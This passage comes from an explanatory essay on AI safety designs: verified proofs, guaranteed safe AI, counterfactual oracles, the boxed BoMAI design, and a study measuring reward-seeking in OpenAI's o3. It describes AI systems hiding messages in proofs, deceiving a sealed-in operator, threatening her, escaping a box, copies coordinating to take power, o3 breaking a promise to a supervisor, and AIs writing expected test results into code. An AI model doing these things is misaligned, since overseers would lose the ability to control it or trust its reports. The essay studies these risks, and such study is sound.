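Mathematicians will want more than a verdict. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years. Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to that work.

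Anyone who reads the proof opens the channel that the thermite was meant to close. Even at one bit per line, 17 million lines carry 17 million bits. A program can strip out the comments and rename the variables, which removes the easiest places to put a message to the reader. But the AI would still have chosen among many valid routes and decided which intermediate results to make prominent, and these choices could influence what a reader works on next. The verifier doesn't check for any of this. Nothing suggests that the Riemann proof contains such manipulation, but a company with an untrusted AI couldn't assume the same about its own proofs.

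Most people would read an explanation in English instead of the code, and the verifier doesn't check explanations. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that when an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may change the meaning to get something Lean will accept. The formal proof is then valid, but it doesn't show that the written one is correct. They report that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about containing superintelligence, this is a result about the general case, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

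The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. About 290 of the results came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, or one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and sometimes proved only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who noticed only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

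A company could store the proof without letting anyone read it. Other programs could use its intermediate results in later proofs, while people saw only whether each proof was valid. This would preserve much of the practical value, but it would be a bad way to do mathematics because no one could learn from the proofs.

### Guarantees about things other than theorems

In 2024 a group of researchers including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed extending this approach from mathematics to AI that acts in the world, and called the result guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how actions lead to outcomes, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The AI must supply a proof that its output meets the specification if the world model is right, and nobody uses the output unless a verifier accepts the proof. The company in the locked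 room might ask for charging software that comes with a proof that the battery will never overheat. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding such work the same year through its Safeguarded AI programme.

The main objection is that a proof is only as good as its specification. Xena gives an example in two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

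That mistake does no damage, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would draw attention to the error. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the company's engineers require that the *reported* temperature never exceeds 60 degrees. Software that always reports 20 degrees meets this requirement, and an AI could prove that it does. The camera in the SmartVault had the same weakness.

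A specification can also be too long for anyone to check properly. In October the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what the Lean statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

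This reasoning is sensible if the mistake is honest, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. It doesn't apply to a hostile AI that wrote both the definitions and the proof, because the AI could have chosen definitions that made the proof work. People would have to write or check the definitions themselves, as they have for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement comes from Mathlib, a library that experts vet.

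The world model can also fail. If it leaves out a chemical reaction that occurs in a damaged battery, the battery may catch fire even though the proof is valid.

Both problems get worse as the guarantee becomes less about machines and more about people. Engineers can define "never opens a network connection" in a few lines and understand every word, but nobody knows how to specify that a recipe won't mislead the chemist who reads it.

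## Designs that remove the reason to manipulate

A company that can't define a misleading answer may still be able to ensure that the AI gains nothing by giving one. Some designs let people read long answers but change what earns the AI its reward. The arguments for these designs rely on the assumption that the AI picks whichever output it expects to earn the most reward.

### The counterfactual oracle

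If the company destroyed every answer unread, the AI would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but it would have no reason to answer well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also designed the low-bandwidth oracle, get around this with a counterfactual oracle, which hides only a few of its answers:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as how much of its capacity a battery cell keeps after 500 charges.
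2. The AI answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer.
3. Usually the device doesn't hide it. The company switches the AI off with a reward of 0, and only then does anyone read the answer.
4. Occasionally the device does hide it, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the measurement and rewards the AI according to how close its answer was.

Let o be the answer and F the quantity that the company measures. The score S(F, o) follows a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting what she really expects. For quantities between 0 and 1, one such rule is S = 1 − (F − o)². If p is the chance that the device hides the answer, the AI's expected reward is

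p × 𝔼[S(F, o) | hidden] + (1 − p) × 0

where 𝔼 means the average over what might happen. The second term covers every case in which somebody reads the answer, and it is zero whatever the reader goes on to do. In the cases covered by the first term, nobody reads the answer, so it can't change F:

𝔼[F | hidden, o] = 𝔼[F | hidden]

With the rule above, the average score for a hidden answer is

1 − Var(F | hidden) − (𝔼[F | hidden] − o)²

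The variance, Var, measures how uncertain F is, and the answer doesn't affect it. The AI can improve only the last term, by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the device hides 1 percent of answers, and the AI predicts with certainty that the cell will keep 80 percent of its capacity. It could answer 0.80, or it could answer 0.99, which would impress the managers enough to buy it a bigger computer.

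| Answer | Reward if hidden | Reward if read | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 − 0.19² = 0.9639 | 0 | 0.009639 |

The honest answer earns more, even if the exaggeration would certainly get the AI its computer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6. Anyone who read this forecast was misinformed, because the company then made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right, but only because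 publishing it had raised the profit.

### Questions that a machine can score

The design works only for questions that a machine can score without anyone acting on the answer, such as what result a standard test will give. The company must run the test the one time in 100 that the device hides the answer, but it can rely on the forecast the other 99 times, which could save a great deal of testing.

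"Invent a better electrolyte" doesn't qualify, because somebody would have to make the electrolyte to score the recipe. A robot laboratory could make it, but then even a hidden answer would affect the world through the robot, and the AI might have a reason to choose its recipe for that effect.

The company also has to give up the hidden answers permanently. If it asked a second oracle the same question, people would probably read the second answer. The first oracle could predict this, and would then be forecasting a world that another oracle had influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again.

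Another drawback is that the AI learns only from hidden answers. If 1 percent of answers are hidden, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. Hiding half would reduce this to 2,000 questions, but the company would never see half of the answers.

Even an accurate forecast can be manipulative if it consists of text. Suppose the company asks an oracle to predict the text of next year's best paper on batteries. If a hostile AI is going to write that paper, an accurate oracle will reproduce the AI's message a year early. Asking for a single number largely avoids this danger.

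### An AI that cares slightly about something else

The 1 percent chance gives the AI only a weak reason to be honest. In the example, exaggerating costs it 0.000361 in expected reward. Suppose that training has also left it with a slight preference for bigger computers. The exaggeration gets it one in 99 percent of cases, so lying is worthwhile if it values the computer at more than

0.000361 / 0.99 ≈ 0.00036

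or about 1/2,700 of the reward for a perfect forecast. If the device hid half of the answers, the AI would have to value the computer about a hundred times as much before lying became worthwhile. The design therefore needs an AI that pursues this reward and almost nothing else, and making the oracle more useful by hiding fewer answers makes this requirement stricter.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the ideal oracle would be blind to the consequences of its predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to make it more likely. The counterfactual oracle design is safer to the extent that it produces this blindness.

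The reward formula may not be essential. Christiano asked whether a plain predictor, trained only to continue a sequence of data, would be enough, and Armstrong (2019) replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the whole design as ordinary training, in which hiding an answer marks that question as a training example. If the AI can't predict which questions the device will mark, it can't behave well only on those, which is an advantage over a test that the AI might recognise. But the post lists several remaining safety problems and disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful".

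A comment in the forum discussion *Oracle paper* describes how an AI that cares only about its reward could still have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a company runs many copies of the same oracle. A copy can't influence anyone if the device hides its answer, but the device doesn't hide most of the other copies' answers. If the copies reason alike, each can treat its own decision to manipulate people as evidence that the others will do the same, instead of considering only what its own answer causes. One of them might then get out, take power and free the rest. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would reason this way, but the proof that readers don't figure in the AI's calculation assumes that it wouldn't.

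### Sealing the operator in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, in which the operator can read everything the AI writes but is shut in a room with it while she does so. The design divides the AI's work into episodes, and the AI chooses its outputs only to maximise its reward for the current episode. During an episode, the AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If she presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets 0 for every remaining step.

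Yudkowsky and Soares warned that Alice would become the AI's arms and legs. In this design, an operator who walks out can still do something for the AI, such as emailing a recipe or hiring someone. But by then she has already given all of the episode's rewards, so nothing she does outside can raise them.

The AI has to learn all this from experience, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it might learn something slightly different. It might conclude that its reward is whatever the operator types, or whatever number the computer has stored. The two theories make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the computer's memory. But an AI that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the box that would later change the stored number.

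The design penalises memory use to make the AI less likely to adopt the second theory. The AI compares many world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get. Each starts with a probability proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use while predicting an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends should need less memory than one in which outside events affect the current rewards, because the latter has to keep track of those events. If β is one half, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less probable. More evidence won't change that ratio as long as both models predict equally well.

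### The theorem and what it assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if it represents the rewards of an episode as something that the AI can't affect by way of the outside world during that episode. Their safety theorem is

lim(β→0) P[there is an i₀ such that, for all i > i₀, ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign] = 1

where ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the world-model that the AI considers most probable at the start of episode i. In other words, if the designers make the memory penalty severe enough, they can make it as likely as they wish that, from some episode onwards, the AI will always plan with a benign model. An AI that does so sees no benefit in gaining power outside the room. A separate theorem says that, in the long run, it will earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses some of its early actions.

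The results rest on these assumptions:

- **Prior support.** The true environment μ is one of the world-models the AI considers (μ ∈ ℳ), and the mentor's way of choosing actions, πʰ, is among the policies it considers (πʰ ∈ 𝒫).
- **Space requirements.** For small enough ε, any model that isn't benign, but whose predictions stay within ε of the truth, needs more memory than μ.
- **A sound box.** Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

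The AI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to satisfy the first assumption, so nobody could build it as described. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" and hope that practical designs will borrow its features.

Their evidence for the second assumption comes from programs that had learned ten simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Programs for larger environments generally used larger neural networks, and the widest layer ranged from 8 units to 1,600 across the networks. These tasks are only loosely analogous to modeling the whole world, and they present the evidence only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

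The theorem also doesn't establish when episode i₀ arrives. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will learn early that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. They expect this to happen well before the AI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans involving it. That seems plausible for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model is trained on text about the outside world before its first episode.

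### Manipulation inside the room

Cohen posted an early version of the design to the AI Alignment Forum as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for criticism. He later replaced the technical part of that version, but the objections about the operator still apply.

Wei Dai objected to calling such an AI benign when it would "hack the operator's mind to give itself maximum reward", if it could. The design removes the AI's incentive to influence the world outside the room, but the AI still has an incentive to influence the operator, because she sets the reward. In Dai's example, the operator describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. The correct answer is yes, but the AI would say no, because if it said yes, she would leave and its rewards would stop. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.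 For other tasks, the AI will produce whatever sounds convincing.

Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, since people can discover it and try again. A team might learn that one proposal was faulty, return with a better understanding of the problem, and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. This would work reasonably well for an electrolyte, which a laboratory can test between episodes, but badly for advice whose faults take twenty years to appear, or for the patient with the emergency.

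Another reader pointed out that the AI will never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator, because manipulation is an easier way to get the same reward. Cohen suggested adding a second person who watches the operator and can cancel the rewards if anything looks suspicious. The reader replied that the harder the operator is to manipulate, the more likely it is that the AI will find some other route easier, such as exploiting a flaw in the box.

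The AI might also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues answer that the AI could carry out the threat only through her, so she could defeat it by leaving and doing nothing. This works if she recognises the threat and stays calm, but not if the AI has already persuaded her that doing nothing would be disastrous.

### The operator who walks out

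An AI seeking high rewards might give the operator a new outlook on life in which generosity to the AI makes sense. She might want to share that outlook after leaving the room, and it could spread even though the AI gains nothing from this. Dai thought that if sessions and answers were long enough, there was a more than 90 percent chance that hypnosis or persuasion of this sort would be the AI's best way to earn reward. He worried more about persuasive bad ideas leading humanity permanently astray than about an operator trying to seize power.

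Cohen replied that surprising outcomes rarely happen unless something selects for them, and this AI selects only for what happens in the room. He added that most people with an unusual new conviction can't cause a catastrophe, and that the AI has no reason to teach the operator how. He conceded that a highly capable AI might produce unprecedented states of mind in the operator, and compared the risk to the worry that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

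His reply is a good reason to expect much less harm than from an AI that chose its words to cause harm. But nobody can calculate how an idea will spread, so we can't calculate a margin of safety as the physicists could from the laws they had. And the side effects may not be random, since a belief that makes someone give a machine top marks could also make her campaign for its release.

Finally, the argument fails if information can leave the room during an episode. The proposed room is a glass box inside layers of vacuum and concrete, with sensors that would trigger explosives if the vacuum failed. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only by waves in matter, moving objects, light or gravitational waves. A reader objected that this is impossible to prove, since any proof depends on a theory of physics and a superintelligence may know a better one. Cohen answered that he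 thought an unknown channel very unlikely, and that people should shut the AI down if they ever discovered one. But if the AI discovered such a channel, it could again gain reward by affecting the outside world, and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Training models not to manipulate

Developers of current models try to give them a motive not to manipulate people, rather than relying on designs that leave them nothing to gain from it. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company's models should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. They may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses. As a rough test, a model has probably gone wrong if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

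Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement rather than impose strict rules. It favours firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, or where a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

A model that really had these values would be safer in the locked room than BoMAI, because it wouldn't try to win the operator's approval by deceiving her. It could also answer questions that no machine can score. But a document can only describe the intended motive. Training rewards behavior, and a model might act honestly because it cares about honesty or because it expects honesty to score well.

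### Models that side with their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would do what the grader scored highly when the people the model was meant to serve wanted something else.

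They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. For the other, they said the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The measure of siding with the grader is

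(share using double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share using double quotes when the leaders prefer them)

A positive result means the model follows the grader. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model told only what the grader likes might infer that everyone else likes it too. Models made this kind of inference in early trials.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the users, the company's leaders or an invented European law. When two of those three conflicted with each other instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

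The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

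In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was more honest than the other when it believed honesty would score well, so an honesty test with a known grader could have made it look safer.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results also don't show how a released model behaves after safety training. But two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests also became more sensitive to the grader's wishes. On one measure, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected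 test results directly into their code.

In the sealed room, the operator is the grader, so a model that sides with its grader would have a strong reason to tell her what she wants to hear. Such a model might still seem ideal for the counterfactual oracle, which needs an AI that pursues its reward.

The exact motive also matters. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, but their test can't tell the two apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motives that training could plausibly produce. A model that wanted its successors to have influence, for example, would still care what the operator did after the door opened. In the counterfactual oracle, it might give up a little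 accuracy in the hidden 1 percent of answers to influence the people who read the other 99 percent.

The company could try the same method on its own oracle, training one copy to believe that only hidden answers earn reward and another to believe that readers' approval earns it. If the two gave different answers, the company would learn that the oracle adjusts its answers to please whoever scores them. If they gave the same answers, it would learn less, because the oracle might not have absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone had implanted the beliefs and hide their real preferences.

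Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI models what they want when this takes few resources, as long as developers don't catch them doing anything dangerous. A model that mainly wants high scores would then gain less by taking control from its developers. In the locked room, this could mean promising the AI full marks for any answer that didn't look dangerous. The AI would no longer need to flatter the operator, but it would also earn nothing extra for designing a better battery, so the company would have to rely on whatever other motives training had given the AI to do good work.
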